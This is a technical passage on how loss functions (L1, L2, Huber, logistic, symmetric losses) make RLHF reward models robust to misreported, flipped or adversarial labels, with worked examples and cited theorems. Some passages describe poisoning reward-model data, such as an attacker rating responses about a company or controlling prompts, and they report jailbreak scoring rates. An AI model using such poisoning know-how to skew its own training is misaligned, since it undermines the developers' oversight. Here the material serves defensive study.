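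Full protection against misreporting can also greatly reduce the average reward. They use Gibbard and Satterthwaite's classic voting theorem to show that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed labeller or always choose between the same two options. With K labellers, such a method achieves at most 1/K of the best average reward in the worst case, however much data there is. Moulin's medians avoid this result only because they apply to a special case, single-peaked preferences on a line.

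To get further, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the trained model can set its average level of each feature independently of the others. The best model then has as much as possible of every feature with a positive weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. Their method, the pessimistic median of maximum-likelihood estimates, has these steps:

1. Fit each labeller's weights separately, using the logistic loss.
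2. Put a confidence region around each labeller's weights.
3. Take the median of each weight across labellers, for every combination of weights that the confidence regions allow.
4. Choose the model whose reward is highest under the least favourable of those medians.

The method is approximately strategyproof. A labeller can gain at most an amount of the order of κ√(d/N) by lying, where κ is larger if that labeller's comparisons leave some possible behaviours poorly covered. Ignoring coverage and logarithms, the shortfall from the best average reward is at most of the order of

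√(d/K) + K√(d/N).

The first term comes from using a median instead of a mean, and the second from estimating the weights. The factor K in the second term remains even if all the labellers want the same thing, so the guarantee is ten times weaker for ten identical labellers than for one alone. This may be a weakness of the proof rather than the method, since the best known lower bound, √(d/N), has no such factor. As the number of labellers grows, the first term disappears only if the median weights approach the mean weights or at least end up with the same signs, which may not happen in a skewed population. The method also requires knowing who gave each label, and the proofs cover only linear reward functions.

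### A sixty/forty split

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B by 1 point, and 40% prefer B to A by 5 points. The mean difference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4, which favours B. The median difference is +1, which favours A. The median method of Kleine Buening and colleagues would also choose A, even with unlimited labellers and data.

If the 40% are corrupted, the median is exactly right and the mean ranks A and B in the wrong order. If they are sincere, 60 of every 100 people gain one point each when A is chosen and the other 40 lose five points each, a net loss of 140 points. If the 40% do prefer B but by only 1 point, and have exaggerated, the true mean difference is +0.2, so A is better by both the mean and the median.

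The ratings are identical in all three cases, so developers can't distinguish the cases by changing the loss or collecting more ratings from the same people. They need evidence from outside the labels, such as the annotators' reasons or signs of a coordinated attack. Without it, choosing between L1 and L2 means guessing who the 40% are.

The mean accounts for how much people care, which matters if a response is a slight annoyance to most people and a serious harm to a few. But this requires that a point mean the same to everyone and that people report honestly. Suppose ratings can express a difference of at most 5 points either way. The 60% whose true difference is +1 could report +5, while the 40% at −5 are already at their limit, so the mean difference would be 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = +1. When everyone exaggerates as far as the scale allows, the mean picks the same winner as a majority vote,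 and the minority loses the protection that justified using the mean.

### What comparisons measure instead

Comparison data from the same population shows only that 60% prefer A. The logistic loss then gives A a lead of log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, whether the minority prefers B by 5 points or by 500. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no deterministic method can always rank responses by their mean reward across the population, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair.

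They call anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input hidden context. The annotator's identity is one example. They show that ordinary preference learning combines people's preferences by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average probability of beating the others. The proof assumes that every pair is equally common in the data and that the reward model can give each response any score. Leaving aside a small regularisation term, the total logistic loss is lowest when

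Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b)  for every response a,

where p(a, b) is the share of people who prefer a to b. The right-hand side is a's Borda count, up to a constant. The left-hand side rises with r(a), so a response with a higher Borda count must also have a higher reward.

Borda count is a majority vote when there are two responses, but with three it can differ from both the mean and the median. The table adds a response C to the sixty/forty example.

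| Response | Rating from the 60% | Rating from the 40% | Mean | Median | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 3.6 | 6 | 0.6 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 0.7 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 0.2 |

The median ranks the responses A, B, C, the mean ranks them B, C, A, and Borda count ranks them B, A, C. B overtakes A under Borda count only because C is in the dataset. Everyone prefers B to C, but 40% prefer C to A. So the reward model's ranking of two responses can depend on which other responses the developers chose to compare. Borda count also isn't strategyproof. If the other 60% claim to prefer C to B, B's win rate falls to 0.4 and A comes first.

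Borda count has the advantages that annotators don't need to agree on what a point means and that their strength of feeling still counts a little. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count is equivalent to converting each person's reward for a response to its percentile among all that person's rewards, then averaging the percentiles. If hidden context adds noise that is independent and identically distributed across responses, Borda count normally gives the same ranking as the mean.

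Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly but hurts poorer students badly. Regression on honest ratings would favour mentioning the grants. They don't conclude that the mean is always better, because the mean gives the most weight to the people with the most extreme preferences, which they think could be quite dangerous.

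Their experiments use Anthropic-HH, in which annotators judged some pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for a model trained on the helpfulness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. The increase from 3.7% to 25.1% came from combining the two sets of labels and did not require anyone to mislabel a pair.

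The alternative they propose, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each response instead of one. Developers can then rank responses by the low end of the range, which penalises those that people judge very differently. In one version, this cut the jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4% and left accuracy on helpfulness unchanged at 66.2%. Developers can also use the predicted ranges to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from hidden context. In another version, that share was 11% for the helpfulness labels, 23% for the harmlessness labels and 47% for the two combined. But their definition of hidden context includes an annotator's random errors, so a high share could mean either that people disagree or that many labels are wrong.

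## Fitting a reward function to corrupted ratings

A reward model has to score responses that nobody has rated, so training fits a function that turns features of a prompt and response into a score, rather than storing a mean or median rating for each response. A wrong rating of one response therefore changes the scores of others, by an amount that depends on both the loss and the features of the wrongly rated response.

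Most of the theory concerns linear models, in which the score is w·x, a weighted sum of d features. A typical reward model is a neural network whose last layer is linear, so the theory also applies to that layer as long as the rest of the network stays fixed.

### One feature and five responses

Suppose each response has one feature, x, and its true score is y = 2x. Four responses have x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, so their correct ratings are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and training fits the slope w in r = wx. If someone records the last rating as 100, minimizing absolute error (L1) still gives a slope of exactly 2, while minimizing squared error (L2) gives 14.3.

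If those four ratings are correct but a fifth response, at x = 20, is rated 0 when it deserves 40, L1 returns 0 and L2 returns 0.14. Both fits are useless, and L1's is slightly worse.

The explanation lies in the slope that each rating implies by itself, y/x. The total L1 loss is

Σ|y − wx| = Σ|x|·|y/x − w|,

which is the absolute error on the implied slopes, with each slope weighted by |x|. The best w is therefore their weighted median, the slope with half of the total weight on either side. In the first example, the implied slopes are 2, 2, 2 and 25, with weights 1, 2, 3 and 4. The three correct ratings hold 6 of the 10 units of weight, so the weighted median is 2, and it would still be 2 if the last rating were a million. In the second example, the wrong rating implies a slope of 0 and has a weight of 20, against 10 for all the others together.

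L2 gives a weighted mean instead, with weights x². The wrong rating has 16 of the 30 units of weight in the first example and 400 of 430 in the second.

The table adds two more cases, along with the Huber loss at a threshold of 1. The true slope is always 2.

| Data | L2 | Huber, k = 1 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four responses, last rating 100 instead of 8 | 14.27 | 2.29 | 2 |
| Four correct ratings, a fifth at x = 9 rated 0 | 0.54 | 1.60 | 2 |
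| Four correct ratings, a fifth at x = 20 rated 0 | 0.14 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Four correct ratings, a fifth at x = 20 rated 10 | 0.60 | 0.525 | 0.5 |

A response whose features are extreme enough to dominate the fit, like the one at x = 20, is called a leverage point. L1 limits the effect of a label's error but not the effect of |x|, so extreme inputs can still distort the fit. The failure is sudden, since L1 is exactly right with the fifth response at x = 9 but returns 0 with it at x = 11.

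A leverage point with a correct label does no harm, since a rating of 40 at x = 20 implies the right slope. On a closed scale, though, an extreme response can spoil a linear fit even when the annotator makes no mistake. In the last row, the scale stops at 10, so an annotator who wants to give 40 has to give 10, and this one rating pulls all three estimates far below 2.

### How many wrong labels L1 tolerates

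The same comparison between correct and wrong ratings applies to linear models with many features. Suppose some weights w* fit the correct ratings exactly. Changing the weights to w* + v changes the prediction for a response with features x by x·v. This raises the absolute-error loss on the correct ratings from zero to the sum of their |x·v|, and lowers the loss on the wrong ratings by at most the sum of theirs. Minimizing absolute error therefore recovers w* exactly if, for every nonzero v, the correct ratings account for more than half of the total Σ|x·v|.

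Karmalkar and Price (2019), in *Compressed Sensing with Adversarial Sparse Noise via L1 Regression*, derive a threshold from this condition. They assume that the features are independent standard normal variables and that an adversary may change any fraction ε of the ratings, but no inputs. For any direction v, x·v is then normally distributed, and the adversary does best by corrupting the ratings where |x·v| is largest. In a normal distribution, the 23.9% of values furthest from zero account for half of the total absolute value. L1 therefore recovers w* for any ε below 0.239, provided the number of ratings n exceeds a constant times d/g², where g = 0.239 − ε. If the honest ratings also contain ordinary noise, the error is at most a constant times the average absolute noise divided by g.

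They also prove that the threshold is tight, so above 0.239 L1 fails on some datasets. A single median tolerates corruption of up to half the ratings. Regression tolerates less because the adversary can concentrate the corruption on the responses with the most leverage.

Textbooks nevertheless disagree about whether L1 regression is robust. Many recommend it for data with outliers, while others give its breakdown point as 0%, the same as least squares. Flores, in *Robustness of ℓ1-Norm Estimation*, traces the disagreement to different assumptions about which data can be corrupted. If the inputs can be corrupted too, a single point far enough out ruins the fit, as the response at x = 20 did, but if only the labels can be, L1 can have a positive breakdown point with any number of features. Some statisticians came to believe that the breakdown point must shrink towards zero as features are added,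 which Flores attributes to a misreading of a 1979 result that allowed corruption in both inputs and labels.

Flores also claims that when the inputs are spread evenly over a unit sphere, L1's breakdown point is about 30% in moderate dimensions and approaches 50% in high ones. This can't be right if an adversary chooses which labels to corrupt. In three dimensions, |x·v| is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for any unit vector v, so the 29.3% of responses with the largest values account for half the sum of |x·v|, and corrupting them is enough to break L1. As the number of dimensions grows, the threshold falls towards Karmalkar and Price's 23.9%. The 50% limit is correct for large datasets if the corrupted labels are chosen at random.

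The error bound of Karmalkar and Price doesn't shrink to zero with ε when honest ratings are noisy. Dalalyan and Thompson (2019), in *Outlier-robust estimation of a sparse linear model using ℓ1-penalized Huber's M-estimator*, prove a bound that does, up to sampling error, for Huber regression with a penalty on the size of the weights. Their starting point is another way to derive the Huber loss. Give every rating its own correction θ, and minimise

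½(y − r − θ)² + k|θ|.

The best correction is zero if the gap between the rating and the prediction is smaller than k. Otherwise, it reduces the gap to k. Substituting this correction into the penalized squared error gives the Huber loss with threshold k, so Huber regression is equivalent to least squares in which any rating can be corrected for a penalty.

Dalalyan and Thompson assume normally distributed features and an adversary who can replace a fraction ε of the labels. If s is the standard deviation of the honest noise and d counts only the features with non-zero weights, the error is of the order of

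s(√(d/n) + ε),

apart from logarithmic factors. No method can improve on this by more than such factors, and earlier proofs for the same estimator had √ε in place of ε. The corruption makes little difference while the number of wrong labels is well below √(dn). With 100 relevant features and a million ratings, that is 10,000 labels, or 1% of the data. Dalalyan and Thompson admit that the constants in their theorem are too large to be of practical use, so it gives a better idea of how the error grows than of how large it is.

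### Corruption that ignores the response

L1 and Huber regression can tolerate far more wrong labels if the errors are independent of the inputs. With one feature x, a rating that is off by b implies a slope that is off by b/x. If x is as likely to be negative as positive, the implied slope is too high as often as it is too low, whatever b is, so the median of the implied slopes stays at the true value.

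d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, build a fast algorithm on this idea. It takes the median of y/x for each feature, subtracts the resulting predictions from the labels, and repeats with fresh data. They also analyse ordinary Huber regression under oblivious corruption, in which the adversary fixes the errors before seeing the inputs. If a share α of the labels is good and the features are normal, the squared error is at most of the order of d/(α²n) once n exceeds a constant times d/α². The good labels can be a small minority. With 90% of labels corrupted, α is 0.1, and the model needs of the order of a hundred times as many ratings as it would with clean ones.

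The theorem extends to inputs that aren't normal, but the errors must then be independent and symmetric around zero. Also, no combination of features can have nearly all its weight on a few responses, which rules out leverage points.

Pesme and Flammarion (2020), in *Online Robust Regression via SGD on the ℓ1 loss*, study a model that sees each rating once and then discards it. This is closer to how developers train neural networks. After each rating, the method adds a small multiple of x to the weights if the prediction was too low and subtracts it if the prediction was too high. The final answer is the average of all the successive weights. For centred normal features, normal noise and corruption that is independent of both, the main term in its squared error is of the order of

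s²d / ((1 − ε̃)²n).

Here ε̃ is an effective contamination fraction, which is smaller than ε because it discounts errors that are small compared with the honest noise. The method works for any ε below 1 and doesn't require knowing ε or s.

L2 also converges to the right weights under these conditions if the errors have finite variance, but it needs more ratings. Errors unrelated to the features average out. In large samples, L2's squared error is about d/n times the sum of the honest variance and the average of b². For L1, it is about d/n times (π/2)s²/(1 − ε̃)². The table gives both multiples of d/n for s = 1, when 10% of ratings are off by a fixed amount, up or down at random.

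| Size of each error, in standard deviations of honest noise | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1.00 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 1.93 |
| 4 | 2.60 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 1.94 |
| 100 | 1,001 | 1.94 |

Careless annotators don't quite fit this model. Someone who gives every response a 5 rates bad responses too high and good ones too low, so the error depends on the true score. If 10% of ratings come from such people, and responses are assigned to them at random, L2 shrinks every weight by 10%. This moves the predicted scores closer together but keeps their order, and the order is often all that matters in a reward model.

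### Rare inputs and the limits of convex losses

L1, L2 and the Huber loss are all convex, meaning their slope never decreases as the prediction rises, so they are easy to minimise in a linear model. In *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2020) prove a lower bound on the error of every convex loss when the inputs can follow any distribution. In their setting, each label is corrupted at random with probability ε, and an adversary chooses the corrupted values. Let R be the largest magnitude the true predictions can have. For any convex loss and any R of at least s/ε, there is a case in which the squared error is at least of the order of ε³Rs. Their own algorithm achieves a squared error of about ε²s², however large R is.

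The proof uses a model with one feature, a true slope of zero, and noise in the honest ratings with a standard deviation of 1. Nearly all responses have x = 1, and a share ε/(10R) have x = −R. The adversary corrupts only ratings at x = 1, setting them to R + 1. With ε = 0.1 and R = 1,000, one response in 100,000 has x = −R. The corrupted ratings push the L1 slope upwards. The rare responses are clear evidence that the slope should be zero, but they have only a tenth of the corrupted ratings' total weight. The fitted L1 slope is about 0.13, which causes a small error for common responses but an error of about 126 for rare ones. The average squared error is about 0.17, while the best possible is of the order of 0.01.

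L2 gives the rare responses much more weight than L1 does, but it also lets bad ratings influence the fit in proportion to their size, and its slope is 9.1. The theorem shows that even the better of the two losses can be far from the best possible, not that they are equally bad.

Chen, Koehler and colleagues avoid the problem by alternating between fitting the model by weighted least squares and lowering the weights of ratings that fit badly. The lowered weights must keep nearly all of the inputs' variation in every direction, so the algorithm can't discard the rare responses as a group.

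This result is compatible with that of Dalalyan and Thompson because normally distributed features exclude inputs that are both very rare and very extreme. It matters less on short rating scales. If scores run from 0 to 4 and honest ratings have a standard deviation of 1, R is at most 4, but the theorem requires R to be at least 10 when ε = 0.1.

Rating scales give no such protection against an adversary who chooses which labels to corrupt. Suppose a feature is 1 for a fraction ε of responses and 0 for the rest. An adversary who can change a fraction ε of the labels can change every rating where the feature is 1, and only those ratings carry information about the feature's effect. Chen, Koehler and colleagues show that no method, convex or not, can then guarantee a squared error below the order of εR².

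### Reward models that regress on ratings

Squared error is the usual loss for reward models trained on ratings. In NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2*, for example, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) add a linear layer to a large language model and use squared error to train the whole network to predict five ratings from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Their largest model scored 92.0% on RewardBench, the best result at the time. RewardBench measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

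The researchers removed bad ratings before training instead of using the loss to limit their effect. At least three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed best, removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and dropped responses on which the remaining ratings still differed by more than 2 points. They discarded about half of all annotations. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

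Part of that rise is automatic, since discarding ratings that disagree increases agreement whether or not those ratings were wrong. The procedure works like the trimmed mean and has the same weakness. If three of five annotators collude, it removes the ratings of the two honest ones. It also removes sincere minority opinions, which the mean is supposed to count.

Still, the data probably matter more than the loss here. The same 70-billion-parameter model scored 88.8% on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2 and 66.1% after training on the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response. The two datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so cleaner ratings account for only some of the gap.

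*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) uses a loss related to L1. To estimate the quantile τ, the loss is τ|r − y| when the rating is above the prediction and (1 − τ)|r − y| when it is below. At τ = 0.5 this is half the L1 loss. Dorka keeps the language model fixed and trains a separate linear layer on its features for each quantile of each attribute, so the linear theory applies directly. A second network, trained on comparisons, sets the weight of each attribute.

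The resulting model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, against 90.8 for ArmoRM, a reward model of the same size that uses squared error. Dorka takes this as a sign that the new model handles label noise better. But the difference is small, and a benchmark score can't separate the effect of noise from that of other changes to the model. The final reward is also the average of the predicted distribution, which moves it back towards estimating the mean. For example, if the quantiles are 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, and 15% of ratings are false tens, the top quantile is 10.

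Two methods that score an agent's behaviour rather than text also use squared error. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) combines it with a classification loss and learns how much weight to give each. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) takes one example from each of n rating classes, ranks them by predicted reward, and penalises the squared difference between each example's rank and its class. Ranks and classes both run from 0 to n − 1, so the difference before squaring cannot exceed n − 1, however extreme the predicted reward is.

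A search turned up no published experiment that corrupts a known share of graded ratings and compares reward models trained with L1, Huber and L2 losses. *CleanRM* (2026) corrects its loss for wrong labels on single responses, but those labels are 0 or 1. The nearest comparisons use human scores with whatever errors they already contain:

- *RELISH* (2026), a method for predicting numbers with language models, had a normalised root-mean-square error of 13.5 with the Huber loss and 13.3 with squared error, averaged over five datasets. The Huber version's predictions correlated better with the true scores.
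- *PEAR* (2026) predicts how much better one translation is than another. Replacing squared error with the Huber loss gave small but consistent gains, which its authors tentatively attribute to a few very large differences in the human scores.

*Remedy-R* (2025), which also evaluates translations, uses a Huber-style penalty because human scores are noisy. It treats gaps of up to 5 points as minor.

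These differences are about as small as the theory predicts for closed scales. If honest ratings on a scale from 0 to 4 have a standard deviation of 1, a wrong rating can be off by at most four standard deviations. With 10% of labels wrong at random, L1 then has an advantage of about a third at most, according to the earlier table, and L2 has a similar advantage when the errors are two standard deviations. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 10, errors can reach ten standard deviations, and L2 could need more than five times as many ratings as L1. A good experiment would therefore vary the length of the scale as well as the loss.

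An experiment comparing L1, L2 and Huber losses would have to control how long training runs. A large network can eventually fit every rating exactly, including the wrong ones, and a perfect fit has zero loss under all three. The choice of loss can only matter if training stops earlier or something else prevents the network from memorising its data.

### Who controls the inputs

Annotators rarely control the inputs, but the people who write the prompts do. More than 95% of the prompts in HelpSteer2 come from ShareGPT, a website where ChatGPT users post their conversations. Wang and colleagues sorted the prompts into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly from them, so small topics are represented as heavily as large ones. The final dataset has 10,681 prompts, or roughly eleven per topic, so a person who had posted a few dozen conversations on an obscure subject could have written most of the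 prompts about it.

Such a person would control the inputs but not the ratings, and honest ratings limit the damage. The risk is greater when one person supplies both, for example when a product asks its users to rate the answers to their own prompts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ratings concern responses that mention a certain company. An attacker supplies 60 of those, all 0, and the 40 honest ratings are all 4. If the model has a separate weight for mentioning the company, L1 scores these responses at 0 and L2 scores them at 1.6. The attacker supplied only 6% of the dataset, but that was a majority of the ratings that determine this weight, so L1 fits the attacker's ratings exactly.

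Developers can limit isolated leverage points by scaling every feature vector to the same length. This doesn't help in the example above, because the attacker's power comes from a group of similar inputs rather than one extreme input. Flores makes the same point about inputs that cluster around one direction.

Pensia, Jog and Loh (2021), in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, propose a more thorough remedy. Before looking at any labels, their filter removes inputs until the features that remain are spread roughly as clean data should be. Huber regression on the remaining data then has an error of order s(√(d/n) + ε√log(1/ε)) for normal features, even if the adversary corrupted both inputs and labels. The filter would delete the response at x = 20 and restore the correct slope of 2.

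This rate depends on the assumptions that the developers know how the clean features vary together and that honest noise is independent of the features. Neither is easy to guarantee for the internal features of a language model. The filter also can't distinguish an attacker's strange prompt from a real user's, so the filtered data may contain few examples that train the reward model to score unusual but genuine requests.

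## Absolute and squared error on a yes/no comparison

On a comparison, the model gives the recorded choice a probability of σ(m), and the label is 1. The two losses on that probability are

L1 = 1 − σ(m)  and  L2 = (1 − σ(m))².

On a yes/no comparison, neither the absolute error nor the squared error can exceed 1, so the classical argument for L1, which relies on unbounded errors, doesn't apply. L1 still has an advantage here, but for a different reason and with a different drawback.

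Developers can also apply the two losses to the margin, with 1 as the target. This gives |m − 1| and (m − 1)², which have no upper limit and penalise a margin of 3 for being too large even though it agrees with the label. Papers often call (m − 1)² simply "squared loss", so it is worth checking which version a result is about. (IPO, an alternative to DPO that the next section covers, squares an error in the margin.)

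### Why uniform flips cancel out under L1

A loss is symmetric if its values for a label and for the reverse of that label add up to a constant. L1 on the probability equals σ(−m), which is why researchers call it the sigmoid loss, and it is symmetric because σ(−m) + σ(m) = 1. If each label flips with probability ε, the expected loss on a pair is

(1 − ε)σ(−m) + εσ(m) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(−m).

Flips therefore multiply every model's average loss by 1 − 2ε and add ε. As long as ε is below one half, the model with the lowest loss on clean labels also has the lowest loss on flipped ones. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, proved this for any number of classes and any distribution of the data. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a kind of converse. If a loss must rank all models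 in the same order before and after flips, on every possible dataset, it has to be symmetric. (Their proof includes models whose scores are partly random.)

With ε = 0.2, clean losses of 0.30 and 0.35 become 0.38 and 0.41. The better model still has the lower loss, but the gap shrinks from 0.05 to 0.03. Flipping a label reverses the sign of the difference between two models' L1 losses on that pair without changing its size. The random variation in this difference therefore stays about the same while its average is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so telling the models apart takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons. That is 2.8 times as many when 20% of labels are flipped and 25 times as many at 40%.

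For a loss ℓ that isn't symmetric, flips also add ε times the sum ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m), which varies with m. This added term penalises confident models under both L2 on the probability and the logistic loss. Under L2, the sum is 0.5 when the model is undecided and approaches 1 as it becomes certain. Under the logistic loss, the sum is 1.39 at m = 0 and 3.10 at m = 3, and it has no upper limit.

### The majority or the probability

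L1 pays for symmetry by losing the strength of a preference. Suppose a share p̃ of the recorded labels favour response A over response B, and the model predicts q. The expected L1 loss is

p̃(1 − q) + (1 − p̃)q = p̃ + (1 − 2p̃)q.

The expected L1 loss is a straight line in q, so the ideal prediction is 1 if p̃ is above one half and 0 if it is below. L1 again estimates a median, which for two values is the majority answer. A response that wins 51% of the time gets the same ideal prediction, and the same infinite ideal margin, as one that wins 99% of the time. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) proved in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* that every symmetric loss capable of finding the majority side has this limitation. In practice, the margin grows until training stops, so its size is a poor measure of how strongly people prefer the response.

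Under L2, the best prediction is again the mean of the labels, which for zeros and ones is p̃. The logistic loss has the same minimiser. Losses that reveal the probability in this way are called proper. But the probability they reveal includes the flips, and the earlier formula for it simplifies to

p̃ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If p = 0.7 and ε = 0.2, p̃ is 0.62, and the margin (the log-odds) falls from 0.85 to 0.49. Larger margins shrink more. A margin of 4 falls to 1.32, and even a unanimous preference gives a margin of only log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39.

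Developers who know ε can recover the original probability as p = (p̃ − ε)/(1 − 2ε). If they assume the wrong ε, they get the wrong strength of preference. For p̃ = 0.62, assuming 10% flips gives p = 0.65 and assuming 30% gives 0.80.

An early version of this correction appears in Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using people's comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. They assumed that a person has a 10% chance of answering at random, which changes the predicted probability from σ(m) to

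0.05 + 0.9σ(m).

Random answers have the same effect as flips at half the rate, so ε is 0.05. The stated reason for the correction is that people make some mistakes even when one clip is far better, while σ(m) alone implies that mistakes disappear as the difference in reward grows. The correction also limits the loss from any one label to −log 0.05, or about 3.0.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the loss instead of the prediction. If ℓ is the logistic loss, they minimise

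[(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

The corrected loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss on the clean label. In the theory, ε is assumed to be known; in practice, it is tuned by cross-validation. The corrected loss has no lower limit because ℓ(−m) keeps growing with m, so a network that has memorised a pair can keep reducing the loss by increasing the margin. Applying the same correction to L1 gives (σ(−m) − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which has the same minimiser as L1, so L1 needs no correction and no estimate of ε.

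### When the ranking survives

A reward model often only needs to put responses in the right order. Nishimori and colleagues prove that if a learned reward ranks every pair correctly, then the language model that maximises it, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, has a higher true average reward than the starting model. They also prove that symmetric losses achieve this ranking despite uniform flips. They assume that data is unlimited, that the majority prefers the truly better response in each pair, that every pair has some chance of appearing in the data, and that flips don't depend on what the responses contain. A later section covers flips that depend on content.

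The theorem guarantees an improvement over the starting model, but the result can still fall far short of the best possible trade-off. Suppose the starting model gives two responses equal probability, and 51% of people prefer the first. The true reward difference is 0.04. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy raises the first response's probability to about 60%. If L1 training has produced a margin of 5, the policy chooses the first response almost every time, even though only 51% of people prefer it.

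Nishimori and colleagues extend the ranking result to every loss that favours the majority side of a single pair, including the logistic loss. The extension needs a further condition for the logistic loss, because the margins of different pairs aren't independent. In the earlier sixty/forty example with three responses, the logistic loss follows Borda count and ranks B first, while L1 ranks the responses A, B, C, which agrees with the majority on all three pairs. The rankings differ even though no label is corrupted, because the preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model.

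Flips cause a similar problem even if the true preferences fit that model. Suppose responses A, B, Y and X have true rewards of 4, 3.5, 1.5 and 0, and annotators compare only A with X, B with Y, and Y with X. The true margins for these pairs are 4, 2 and 1.5. When 20% of the labels are flipped, training with the logistic loss gives margins of 1.32, 0.99 and 0.80. This puts A 1.32 above X and B 1.79 above X, so B ranks above A. Each pair that the annotators compared is still in the right order, but the margin between A and X has shrunk by more than the other two combined.

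L2 on the probability produces the same reversal, while L1 gives no reliable order for A and B because the model learns only that both beat X. Putting the correct ε into the predicted probability, as Christiano and colleagues did, restores the right order. The reversal also can't happen under the logistic loss if every pair is equally common and the model can give each response any score, because flips then change all the Borda counts by the same formula, which keeps their order.

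Linear reward models can fail more badly. Van Rooyen and colleagues cite a result by Long and Servedio (2010) for a family of convex losses that includes the logistic loss. For any such loss and any flip rate above zero, there is a dataset that a linear model could rank perfectly, but where the linear model that minimises the loss does no better than guessing.

For example, suppose each response has two features. The better response's features minus the worse one's are (1, 0) in a quarter of pairs, (0.02, 0.1) in another quarter and (0.02, −0.02) in the remaining half. A positive weight on the first feature and zero weight on the second ranks every pair correctly. But with 10% of labels flipped and unlimited data, minimizing the logistic loss gives weights of 2.45 and 9.27, which rank the (0.02, −0.02) pairs incorrectly.

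The first weight would have to be about 100 to give the other pairs a margin of 2. Pairs of the first kind would then have margins of about 100, and each flipped label among them would have a loss of about 100. Under L1 or L2 on the probability, a flipped label has a loss of at most 1, and the minimiser of either loss ranks all the pairs correctly.

L2 on the margin is convex but tolerates uniform flips, so convexity isn't the whole problem. *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* (Manwani and Sastry, 2011) shows that with a linear model and unlimited data, such flips multiply every weight under (m − 1)² by 1 − 2ε, so all the scores shrink by the same factor and keep their order. This guarantees only that flips make the ranking no worse than it would have been with clean labels. In the example above, L2 on the margin already ranks half the pairs wrongly on clean data, with weights of 1.05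 and 5.44. The paper also shows that the guarantee fails when the flip rate varies between examples.

A flexible model avoids the problem with features. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that if a model's margin can vary freely for every input, any loss that yields the majority side on clean data also yields it after uniform flips. A large reward network trained on many comparisons of every pair comes close to this. In that ideal case, with Bradley–Terry preferences, L1, L2 and the logistic loss all give the right ranking, so any difference between them must come from how training works on limited data.

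### How hard each pair pulls

Training changes a pair's margin in proportion to the slope of the loss. The table gives the size of that slope when the model ranks the pair against the label by a margin of 3, when it scores the pair as a tie, and when it ranks the pair with the label by a margin of 3.

| Loss | m = −3 | m = 0 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 on the probability, 1 − σ(m) | 0.045 | 0.25 | 0.045 |
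| L2 on the probability, (1 − σ(m))² | 0.086 | 0.25 | 0.004 |
| Logistic, −log σ(m) | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| L1 on the margin, \|m − 1\| | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L2 on the margin, (m − 1)² | 8 | 2 | 4 |

(At m = 3, the two losses on the margin push it down towards 1, while the others push it further up.)

The slope of the logistic loss approaches 1 as the model's disagreement with a label grows, so a badly contradicted label has about the same pull as it would under L1 on ratings. The closest counterpart to L2 on ratings is L2 on the margin, where the pull keeps growing. L1 and L2 on the probability are both redescending, which means that a label's pull shrinks toward zero as the model disagrees with it more. Under L1 on ratings, the pull stays constant instead.

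Suppose a network has learned to rank a group of similar pairs correctly with a margin of 3. A correct label on such a pair has m = 3, and a flipped label has m = −3. Under the logistic loss, the gradient from a flipped label is about 20 times as large as the gradient from a correct one. Under L1 on the probability, the two gradients are equal in size, so the more numerous correct labels always outweigh the flipped ones and the margin keeps growing. L2 on the probability has the same 20-to-1 ratio as the logistic loss, although both gradients are much smaller. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the gradients under the logistic loss and L2, which are both proper losses, balance at a margin of log 4, or 1.39, where the predicted probability is 0.8.

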